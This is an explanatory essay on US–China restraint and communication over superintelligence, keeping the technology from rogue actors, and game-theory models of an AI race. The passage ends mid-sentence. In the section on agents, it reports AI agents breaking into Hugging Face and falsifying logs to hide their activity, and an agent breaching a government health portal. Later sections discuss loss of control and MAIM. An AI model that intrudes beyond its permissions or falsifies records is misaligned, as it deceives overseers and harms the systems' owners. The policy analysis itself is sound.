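# Restraint and communication between two superintelligent powers, and keeping superintelligence from rogue states and nonstate actors

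## The situation: two rivals, one technology and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, including AI research and military planning. No government or company is known to have it. The United States and China lead the development of AI, and if both came to hold superintelligence, each would face a rival whose systems could plan better than its generals and get past the people who guard its networks. Their position would resemble that of the United States and the Soviet Union in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The two governments would need rules about what neither will do, a way to warn each other of accidents and a way to check compliance. They would also have a reason to work together, since neither would want hostile states,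 terrorists or criminals to have superintelligence.

### Superintelligence and "SI"

Since September 2026 the word has had a second meaning in official American usage. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and that government documents should use "super intelligence", or SI, as MeriTalk reported in *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. A week later he signed an executive order to that effect (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). Under the order, SI means whatever American law already defines as artificial intelligence. Mondaq's legal commentary *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* gives the statutory definition, which is in substance a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations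 or decisions in pursuit of goals set by humans. Spam filters and programs that score loan applications both meet that definition.

Researchers use the term far more narrowly. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* describes superintelligence as a theoretical stage at which machines surpass human abilities in every domain. That bar is slightly higher than "nearly every", and the difference could matter one day, because a system might outclass every human at AI research and military planning while remaining poor at some other task. Spelling does not distinguish the two meanings, since MeriTalk prints the administration's term as one word, as researchers do.

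The "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which the two governments announced after their September summit, is a dialogue about AI. The White House also claimed in its fact sheet that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese record gives that claim little support. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with the same purpose. When reporters asked about the discrepancy, a ministry spokesperson replied that China respects the American choice of term, which falls short of adopting it, as Xinhua reported in *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping "seemed to like" the name; Beijing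 neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*. Both names refer to the same arrangement, and neither is evidence of what any laboratory has built.

If an agreement between the two powers used the American term SI, an act of Congress could also change what the agreement covered. Trump's order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition of the term. A rule about superintelligence proper would have to describe it in other terms, such as the tasks a system can perform.

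### Weights, training, chips and agents

A modern AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. Training sets the weights. The developer's computers give the model a passage of text, have it predict the next word or part of a word, measure the error and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of words. Later rounds of training reward the model for solving problems and finishing tasks. Developers don't write the resulting abilities in by hand, so they often learn what a model can do, and what it will do unasked, only by testing it.

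Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and a common rule of thumb puts the total at six FLOP for each weight and each piece of text. Take an invented model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion pieces of training text:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A specialised AI chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 9,500 years for this. A hundred thousand such chips would need 35 days, a very large building and as much electricity as a town uses. At two bytes per weight, the finished file takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, and running one copy takes a small fraction of the chips that training took. Most of the difficulty in keeping such systems from others comes from the contrast between the vast, visible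 effort of training and the small file it produces.

People can acquire a model's abilities without stealing anything. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. A customer can still acquire some of that model's abilities by training a second model on its answers, which is called distillation.

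An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out a task of many steps without a human approving each one. Reports from 2026 give some indication of how capable the strongest systems have become. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and falsified logs to try to conceal their activity, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The agents did competent work in one demanding field, but this is not superintelligence. Tom's Hardware, in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), judges the latest models "nowhere near" that level, though it offers no measurement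 and its judgement could soon be out of date.

### The nuclear vocabulary

Much of the thinking about two superintelligent rivals uses terms from the Cold War. One is mutual vulnerability, which means that each side can do the other unacceptable harm even after being attacked. From the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both kept missiles on submarines that the other could not reliably find, so neither could expect a first strike to prevent retaliation. Some strategists have proposed an AI counterpart, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each power deters the other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt.

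Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first when tension rises. It can depend more on hardware than on intentions. Suppose two rivals have 100 missiles each, in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires everything destroys 50 silos and has nothing left, while the victim still has 50 missiles, so striking first is foolish. If each missile carries ten warheads, 20 missiles carry the 200 needed to destroy all 100 silos, and the attacker keeps 80 missiles in reserve. Each government knows that the other can make the same calculation, so in a crisis both have a reason to strike first.

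Superintelligence could create the same hurry for a different reason. If one power were close to having it, and the other believed that whoever got there first would stay ahead for good, the power that was behind would have a motive to act before its rival got there. Trump expressed roughly that belief at the United Nations when he said of the race with China, "Whoever wins, superintelligence wins."

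The security dilemma explains how two states can end up less safe although neither wants war. One state takes a step to protect itself, and the other cannot tell whether that step is defensive or preparation for an attack, so it responds in kind. American controls on AI technology going to China show this pattern. Washington presents them as defensive. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators expected the controls to tighten and argued that they would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If the commentators are right, the controls will reduce American leverage over the firms they were meant to hold back.

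Arms control limits what a state may possess or do. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. A confidence-building measure leaves forces as they are and is meant to reduce the fear of attack, usually through notice or an exchange of data. In 1988, the same two governments agreed to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. A line for reporting AI accidents would also be a confidence-building measure. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the dialogue with China could serve as a confidence-building measure, and that the limited results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

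Nonproliferation means preventing more states or groups from acquiring a dangerous capability. Unlike arms control, it targets those who don't yet have the capability, and the states that lead the effort usually have it themselves and intend to keep it.

### Where the comparison holds

As in the Cold War, two countries lead, but the size of the gap between them is disputed. Trump says that the United States leads "by a lot". McGuire agrees that it has an advantage but thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which he expects to complicate any talks on cooperation. The Cold War record supports that expectation. Washington and Moscow signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, once the Soviet Union had drawn roughly level. Limits offer little to a leader who expects to pull away, or to a follower who expects to catch up and would have the gap frozen instead.

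Both governments also have cause to fear accidents. The experts VOA interviewed describe how an autonomous system could trigger a cyberattack or disrupt critical infrastructure, starting a crisis that neither side intended. Xi said at the White House that AI must remain "always under human control", while Trump publicly ridiculed warnings that it could "kill us all". American officials nonetheless acted on the narrower worry about accidents before the summit by proposing an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

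A shared interest in keeping others out can easily be inferred, but there is little documentary evidence of it. The Chinese summary of the summit includes a classic nonproliferation pledge, that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, but nothing comparable on AI. Both powers are actively spreading the technology. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times, and promoting American AI is part of Kratsios's programme, according to Mondaq. The two may also disagree about whom to exclude. "Rogue state" is a label that one government applies to another it regards as hostile and undeterred, and Washington and Beijing apply it differently. In the spring of 2026 the State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms on the ground that their satellite images had helped Iran to strike American forces, as reported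 in Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Still, the Iran pledge suggests that two governments can agree that a particular state should not have a particular weapon even if they disagree about nearly everything else that state does.

### Where it fails

Nuclear nonproliferation depends on controlling a physical material that is hard to make and can be weighed. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a threshold of eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a first bomb might take, and its inspectors can check whether that much is missing. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft, and one copy can become a thousand within hours. Chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium because they are scarce, physical and difficult to manufacture, but unlike plutonium they sit in ordinary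 commercial data centres all over the world.

Governments built the bomb in their own laboratories, but private firms build AI, so a president who promises restraint is making a promise on behalf of companies that he may not control and whose accidents he may not hear about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that before either government could pass on a warning, both would need domestic systems that require the major firms to report serious incidents.

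AI's civilian uses make any limit on it harder to accept. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, but a power reactor is a different machine from a warhead and usually runs on fuel unsuited to a bomb. With AI, the same weights may both design a drug and plan a cyberattack. A cap on military capability would then also limit medicine, software and economic growth. Kratsios has told the Security Council that the United States intends to pursue "permissionless innovation".

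An AI race also has no obvious stopping point. A state with enough warheads to retaliate after an attack gains little from another thousand, which gave American and Soviet negotiators numbers to settle on. No one knows of a comparable level of AI beyond which further advances would not be worth having. If two powers agreed to limit computing, better training methods might make the limit meaningless by the next year, because developers could reach a forbidden capability with the permitted amount.

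The deepest difference is that an AI system, unlike a warhead, may not stay where its owner puts it, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed. A more capable system might act against its owner's wishes on a far larger scale. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic, another leading American developer, listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in its share prospectus. For two nuclear-armed rivals, such systems create a problem of attribution with no close Cold War equivalent. One government could truthfully say that it had not ordered an attack, even if the attack came from its territory and its technology, and the other would have minutes or hours to decide whether to believe it.

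### Two tasks that use the same tools

Two powers in this position would have two tasks. The first is restraint, which means that each holds back from steps it could take because it expects the other to do the same. The second is denial, which means keeping superintelligence from rogue states and nonstate actors (criminal or terrorist groups, companies and individuals acting without a government's authority).

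The United States and the Soviet Union could pursue nuclear restraint between themselves and denial to others more or less separately. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons had to accept inspection, so Washington and Moscow could support intrusive checks on third countries without opening their own arsenals. AI doesn't allow this separation, because the measures that would keep a terrorist group out are mostly the ones each power already uses against the other. The security that protects weights from a criminal gang also protects them from Chinese or American intelligence. Axios reported that Kratsios, who speaks for Washington on AI diplomacy, accused Chinese entities in a White House memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. If his engineers explained to their Chinese counterparts how American laboratories guard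 their weights, so that both countries could keep thieves out, they would be showing the party he accuses of theft what defenses it had to get past. Chip controls raise a similar difficulty. To keep advanced chips from others, both powers would need to watch where the chips go. But the United States uses its control over chips to hold China back, and China responds by building its own supply, which Washington would have no means of tracking.

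Each task also affects whether the other succeeds. If the two leaders slowed down together, third states and open-weight developers would have time to close the gap, so the leaders could keep a promise of restraint only as long as denial worked. If denial failed, restraint could fail too. For example, a criminal might use a stolen model to attack an American hospital network, leaving every technical trace pointing to the Chinese laboratory that trained it.

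## What the United States and China had agreed by December 2026

By 4 December 2026, the United States and China had agreed in writing to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, to hold a dialogue between officials on AI, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to one American cabinet member, their presidents also agreed in conversation that humans must take part in major military decisions. None of these agreements is specific to superintelligence as researchers define it, and none yet helps keep such systems from third parties.

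### Unofficial talks, Geneva and the nuclear statement

Private experts from the two countries began discussing AI and national security before their governments did. In 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began Track II talks, which are unofficial talks between experts from two countries, often held with their governments' knowledge. John Allen, a retired American general who then headed Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the two sides. They discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how closely humans should supervise such weapons. Participants in such talks can't commit their governments, but they can find out with little risk which ideas the other side would refuse.

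On 15 November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met south of San Francisco and agreed to start official talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* advised settling on a few concrete, tractable issues, since the talks might otherwise become "another forum for ritual airing of grievances".

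The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reported that both sides called the meeting "constructive". The agenda was broader than Brookings had advised. According to *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026), it covered the technology's risks, global governance and other issues of mutual concern. American officials complained of Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained of American restrictions on their AI industry. Sun, who works at CISS, credits the meeting with making AI a standing item in government dialogue. This gives the meeting too much credit, since the two governments did not hold a second one for more than two years.

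The Geneva talks may still have led to a later agreement. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their written summaries. The Chinese AI policy newsletter aisafetychina traces a later agreement to the Geneva dialogue, probably the Lima statement, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Human supervision of weapons had also been on the Brookings–Tsinghua agenda for five years, which suggests but does not prove that those discussions had some influence.

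The Lima statement was the sort of narrow, concrete item that Brookings had recommended. Both governments gave up little by making it, because neither had announced any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. The statement still allows software to detect a supposed attack, rank the possible responses and put them before a president who has minutes to choose. Neither side can inspect the other's launch procedures to see whether a human really decides.

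### Beijing, May 2026

Formal contact then lapsed. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, noted in *Foreign Policy* in September 2026 that the United States and China had held no official dialogue on AI in the two years after Geneva, even as accidents involving the most advanced systems became more frequent. CISS published a Chinese version of her article, Xiao (2026), *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (roughly, "China and the United States Should Build AI Safety Together").

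During Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. A spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, Guo Jiakun, confirmed the agreement four days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo spoke of promoting the development of AI and improving its governance, but named no particular danger.

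Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, went much further. He counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, as aisafetychina reported, and promised a protocol to keep nonstate actors from the strongest models. Of everything the two governments have announced on AI since 2023, only this promise directly concerns denying others access to powerful AI. Its premise is plausible, since South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) described both governments as worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. But by December neither government had published an agreed rule about who may have which model.

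In DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned the competition over technology and digital infrastructure, which it ranks among the most consequential parts of the relationship.

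In July, Reuters reported that the United States and China planned to hold the first AI talks of Trump's presidency before Xi's visit to Washington in late September, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who leads on trade, held talks on 20 September. Bessent concentrated on the incident channel in the preparatory meetings, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), in the Greek technology publication InfoCom. Between May and September, the American emphasis appears to have moved from keeping models away from third parties to warnings between the two powers.

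### The two texts of September

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published separate lists of results instead of a joint statement. The White House posted its list, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), shortly before midnight Washington time on 25 September. The Chinese list appeared on the websites of the State Council and the Foreign Ministry on the 26th.

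The passages on AI probably come from a common draft. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints them one after the other, and they match almost clause for clause, with three differences. Each has three sentences, which cover, in order, a dialogue on risks and benefits, a date for the next exchange, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

The American and Chinese texts differ in the disputed name, SI or AI, and in tense. In the American text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries "established" the dialogue, as though it already existed, while in the Chinese text they "agree on the establishment" of it. The date of the next exchange also differs. The White House version is "by November 2026" and the Foreign Ministry version is "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have satisfied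 only the American wording.

These differences matter because the two governments had no working arrangement and there is little else to go on. They also matter because the governments could agree on exact words when they wanted to. Both lists describe the relationship as one of strategic stability "on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), from May, has only "fairness and reciprocity", so the governments had negotiated the addition of "respect" by September. They had not agreed on a common name for the technology.

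China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also lists an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This item does not mention AI but could be relevant to it. The American list in Tulsa Today has no equivalent. If the memorandum were concluded and an AI system then caused a military incident, officers and civilian officials might have two communication channels to choose from. Neither government has explained how the two would work together.

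Both texts refer to a "next" exchange, which implies that the governments counted the September talks as the first. It is unclear from press coverage of the Shenzhen summit whether officials held the exchange due in November.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Three accounts of what they agreed about AI have come out, and they don't match.

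Trump told the American network NBC that he and Xi had talked about SI and agreed that they "both have a strong interest", and "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails". He added that they had not got into the definition. These quotations come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and may have been translated from Japanese, since the article converts dollar sums into yen. It also quotes Trump as opposing "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI", while VOA quotes what seems to be the same remark as opposition to "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. The gist is probably right, but the exact wording is too uncertain to rely on. Even if the wording is accurate, Trump said only that both leaders think guardrails are a good idea, without naming any act that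 either has ruled out.

Bessent was more specific. On 20 November he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, according to the Reuters account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described this in three ways during the interview: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. The first version is far broader than the other two, so anyone writing a rule would have to choose between them. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for a sailor would violate the first version but probably not the others.

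The Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua, appeared in English in the Beijing newspaper Global Times (2026). In it, Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He had said nearly the same at the White House in September. The account presents this as something the two sides should do, and it does not mention military decisions.

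According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Bessent may still have reported the conversation accurately, and Beijing has not contradicted him, but China left what he had called one of the trip's major achievements out of its own account of the meeting. It may have done so because a published promise to keep a human in each decision would slow its armed forces down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that they have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. It is equally possible that Xi agreed only to the general principle of human control and that Bessent added the military application.

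Bessent described a much wider rule than the Lima statement of 2024. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report on the Shenzhen meeting from Centrum.cz, points out that his rule would cover major military operations in general, while Biden and Xi had dealt only with nuclear weapons. The Lima statement is still firmer, because both governments wrote it down.

### What each undertaking requires

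| Date | Undertaking | Who reports it | In writing? | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Hold government talks on AI | Both governments | Yes | Meet; they did so in Geneva in May 2024 |
| 16 November 2024 | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Both governments | Yes, in separate summaries | Leave that decision to a person; no means of checking |
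| May 2026 | Hold a dialogue on AI between governments | Both governments | In a Chinese spokesperson's statement | Meet; no date given |
| May 2026 | Draw up a protocol to keep nonstate actors from the strongest models | Bessent | No published text | Nothing until a protocol exists |
| 25–26 September 2026 | AI dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments | Yes, in separate texts | Hold one further exchange, by or in November |
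| 25–26 September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Yes, in separate texts | Set up a channel; no date given |
| 26 September 2026 | Military memorandum on crisis communication | China | Yes, in the Chinese text | Conclude it "as soon as possible" |
| 19 November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" | Trump | No | Nothing; the leaders did not define the term |
| 19 November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent | No | Uncertain, since China has not confirmed it |

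Most entries in the last column involve holding a meeting or setting something up. Only the two on human control would restrain how either power uses its forces, and only one of those is in writing. Nothing in the table limits what either side may build, though the danger of a race to superintelligence would come from what they build.

### What is still missing

The September texts devote one sentence each to the incident channel. The American–Soviet memorandum that created the Moscow hotline in 1963 came with an annex that specified the cable route and the teleprinters. For the AI channel, the two governments have yet to settle, or at least to publish, the following:

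- who staffs each end, in which agency, and whether someone is there at night;
- which incidents justify a call, and how serious they must be;
- whether a government that knows of such an incident has a duty to call, and how soon;
- whether the other government has a duty to answer;
- what information each side will hand over, and what the other may do with it;
- when the channel will start work.

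Within days of the summit, InfoCom identified three of these gaps: the incidents, the information and the starting date. Coverage of Shenzhen two months later gives no sign that anyone had closed them.

Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into the control network of a Chinese power grid, and the company tells Washington within the hour. The September texts don't oblige Washington to tell Beijing. They also don't name the office in Beijing that should take the call if an official decides to make one anyway. Whoever answers has no agreed list of facts to ask for, and has to judge from a stranger's voice whether the call is a warning or a cover story for an attack. Two governments on good terms might be able to improvise a response.

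The military understanding is even less detailed. Neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They have not said which actions count as major. It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation at the start or would have to confirm each strike, a question that Centrum.cz raises. Liao thinks the preparatory work is missing too, because experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he told VOA.

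Track II is an obvious place for such preparation, since experts can work through an embarrassing scenario without either government having to admit that it is realistic. *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a CISS discussion held soon after the Beijing summit, considers what unofficial talks can contribute and lists insufficient mutual trust among the obstacles. Before the September talks, Xiao argued that official dialogue could not end the rivalry but could help manage shared risks and build technical confidence if the governments moved quickly and with clear aims. The public texts reflect her view that talking is worthwhile, but clear aims are hard to find in them, and they don't show whether she influenced the outcome.

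### Reservations on both sides

Trump has reservations about rules. Before the September summit he wrote that SI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to the AFP report in Khaleej Times. In Shenzhen, around the time he spoke of minimum guardrails, he also rejected global regulation. The two positions are compatible if the guardrails stay bilateral and few. He accepts that the technology has "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", as VOA quoted him. His position leaves room for an incident channel, but would be hard to reconcile with an international inspectorate or a cap on training.

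Bessent takes a similar position. He says the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, AsiaOne reported, he called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said attackers are using in cyberattacks. A government that sees its lead as a defence will not readily agree to anything that narrows it.

China's view of a slowdown is harder to establish. The main evidence that Beijing refused one is Trump's own statement, "That is China's position also", which followed his remark about leaving SI where it is. The Chinese list of September and Xinhua's account of Shenzhen neither propose nor reject a slowdown. Other evidence is indirect. Chinese officials have described the dialogue as a way to advance AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).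 Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators also claimed Washington had wanted the September talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. Anyone who believed that would see an American proposal to slow down as an attempt to stop China from overtaking the United States.

Beijing's clearest objection is to American controls on advanced chips, which neither of the September lists mentions. The two governments thus left the most contentious part of their technological rivalry out of their dialogue. The omission probably made agreement easier, and it left Washington free to tighten the controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times. The presidents still met, so the dispute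 over chips has not yet stopped the talks on safety, but it may make officials in Beijing less willing to trust an American warning.

There appears to have been no further step by 4 December. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs will take up some of their time. AsiaOne quoted Bessent as approaching that meeting with "a very realistic point of view". The easiest step to take there would be for both governments to publish a sentence on military decisions in identical wording. If Beijing declined even that, Bessent's account of Shenzhen would seem much less credible.

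## Judging whether each side has reason to hold back

The two presidents could agree in Miami that guardrails are desirable and still each have reason to break them. Restraint lasts when breaking it would leave a government worse off, which depends on a few facts about the technology and on what each government believes about the other. A game with two players and two moves helps identify those facts.

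### Two versions of one game

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to push or hold back, without seeing the other's decision. Pushing means taking some dangerous step, such as letting AI systems conduct AI research with no humans involved, and holding back means not taking it. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each side, with the American figure first.

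| | China holds back | China pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States pushes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A power that pushes alone gains a lead, but it also risks losing control of its own system, so it ends up slightly worse off than if both had held back. Let q be the probability, in Washington's eyes, that Beijing holds back. Washington can then expect:

Hold back: 4q

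Push: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

Holding back is at least as good as pushing when 4q ≥ 2 + q, or q ≥ 2/3, where q is the probability that the other side holds back. If Washington puts that probability at 60 per cent, it should push, even though both countries would prefer mutual restraint. The obstacle in this game is distrust, which reassurance can remove.

If the lone pusher's gain rises from 3 to 5, because a lead seems likely to bring lasting dominance or pushing looks safe, then pushing is worth 5q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 3q, which exceeds 4q for every possible q. Beijing faces the same payoffs, so both push and get 2 each. Reassurance alone can't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because even if Beijing were certain to hold back, Washington would get 5 by pushing and only 4 by holding back.

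A penalty for pushing ahead alone might give each side a reason to hold back. The lone pusher's expected loss is the chance of being caught times the size of the penalty. If its rival is sure to hold back, that loss must be at least 1 to reduce the payoff from pushing from 5 to the 4 it would get by holding back. A 25 per cent chance of losing 4 is just enough, but governments are never sure of their rivals. A 50 per cent chance of losing 4 reduces the lone pusher's payoff to 3, which restores the original game and its two-thirds threshold. A penalty that barely cancels the temptation therefore works only between powers that trust each other completely, and such powers would have little need for it.

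The threshold also depends on the payoff of 0 for a power that holds back while its rival pushes. If that payoff were 1, the threshold in the original game would drop from two-thirds to one-half. A country that can survive being cheated can therefore hold back with less confidence that its rival will do the same.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, derives the same two games from more basic quantities. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. In the model, the country that reaches AGI first receives a prize worth A, and the other receives one worth B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x, below one-half, of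 arriving first. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which stands for loss of control, misuse or war. Accelerating alone improves a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, they can both gain by holding back together.

Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that accelerating alone is worth an extra 2. If c is 3, holding back makes sense when the rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same, as in the table. If c is 1, accelerating is always better. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same harms and benefits, but real governments may not, and one government that thinks the danger small is enough to make both accelerate. If Beijing puts c at 3 and Washington at 1, for example, Washington will accelerate whatever it expects Beijing to do, and Beijing, foreseeing this,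 will accelerate too.

Rivals usually meet more than once, and the fear of retaliation tomorrow can keep them honest today. Abraham and colleagues therefore let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, with a probability p that it doesn't arrive in a given round. In the simplest case, where each country sticks to one policy, mutual restraint is stable if

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

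Here C is what a country gains in an ordinary round when both go slowly, and F is what it would gain by speeding up alone. With the numbers above and c = 1, the middle bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each round, a country need only gain about 0.05 more per round by going slowly than by speeding up. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must gain 1 more. Restraint gets harder as AGI looks closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to punish cheating. AI companies also probably earn more by speeding up, which would make C − F negative. Restraint in the dilemma would then have to depend on the threat that cheating would start an all-out race.

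### Which game the two powers are in

Analysts disagree about how much the lone pusher would gain and how long the gain would last. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the contest as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, in which no single breakthrough decides the outcome. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also expects many small steps. He thinks superintelligence will arrive in some fields years before others, and that laboratory and factory work will still slow the use of discoveries. If these accounts are right, the lone pusher's figure is closer to 3 than to 5.

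Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think it could be much higher because of what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the work of designing better AI systems. A country that started one could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage, since its research would run at machine speed while its rival's did not. They note that leading AI companies are planning for this. Those plans don't prove that it will work, but a government that waited for proof might not have it until a rival had already succeeded.

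The same process also makes pushing riskier, because a recursion leaves humans little opportunity to check what the systems are building, and the country that starts one may lose control of the result. In "The Manhattan Trap", Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use game theory to argue that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they argue that a race would make great-power war and loss of control more likely and would undermine liberal democracy. A head of government who found this convincing would be in the game with the 3. Trump's mockery of warnings that AI could kill everyone suggests that he is not convinced.

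China might also want restraint for reasons that have little to do with danger. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of AI arms control, argues that China knows it is behind in models and hardware and would benefit from slowing everyone else while it speeds up. That would be cheating, and both players in the table have the same incentive to do it. A government can support a slowdown while planning to break it, so Chinese enthusiasm for one would be weak evidence of which game Beijing thinks it is in.

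According to Mazarr, American officials assume that they lead and can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition with no decisive defeat approaching. These beliefs are mildly encouraging because a side that holds them expects to gain little by pushing ahead while the other holds back. But they could change within weeks if one laboratory announced a sudden advance.

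### *Superintelligence Strategy* and the threat of sabotage

The best-known plan for dealing with the worse of the two games is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It has three pillars. Nonproliferation would keep advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means strengthening a country's economy and armed forces through AI, for example by making more chips at home. Deterrence is the task of MAIM, under which each power threatens to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. It would work roughly as follows:

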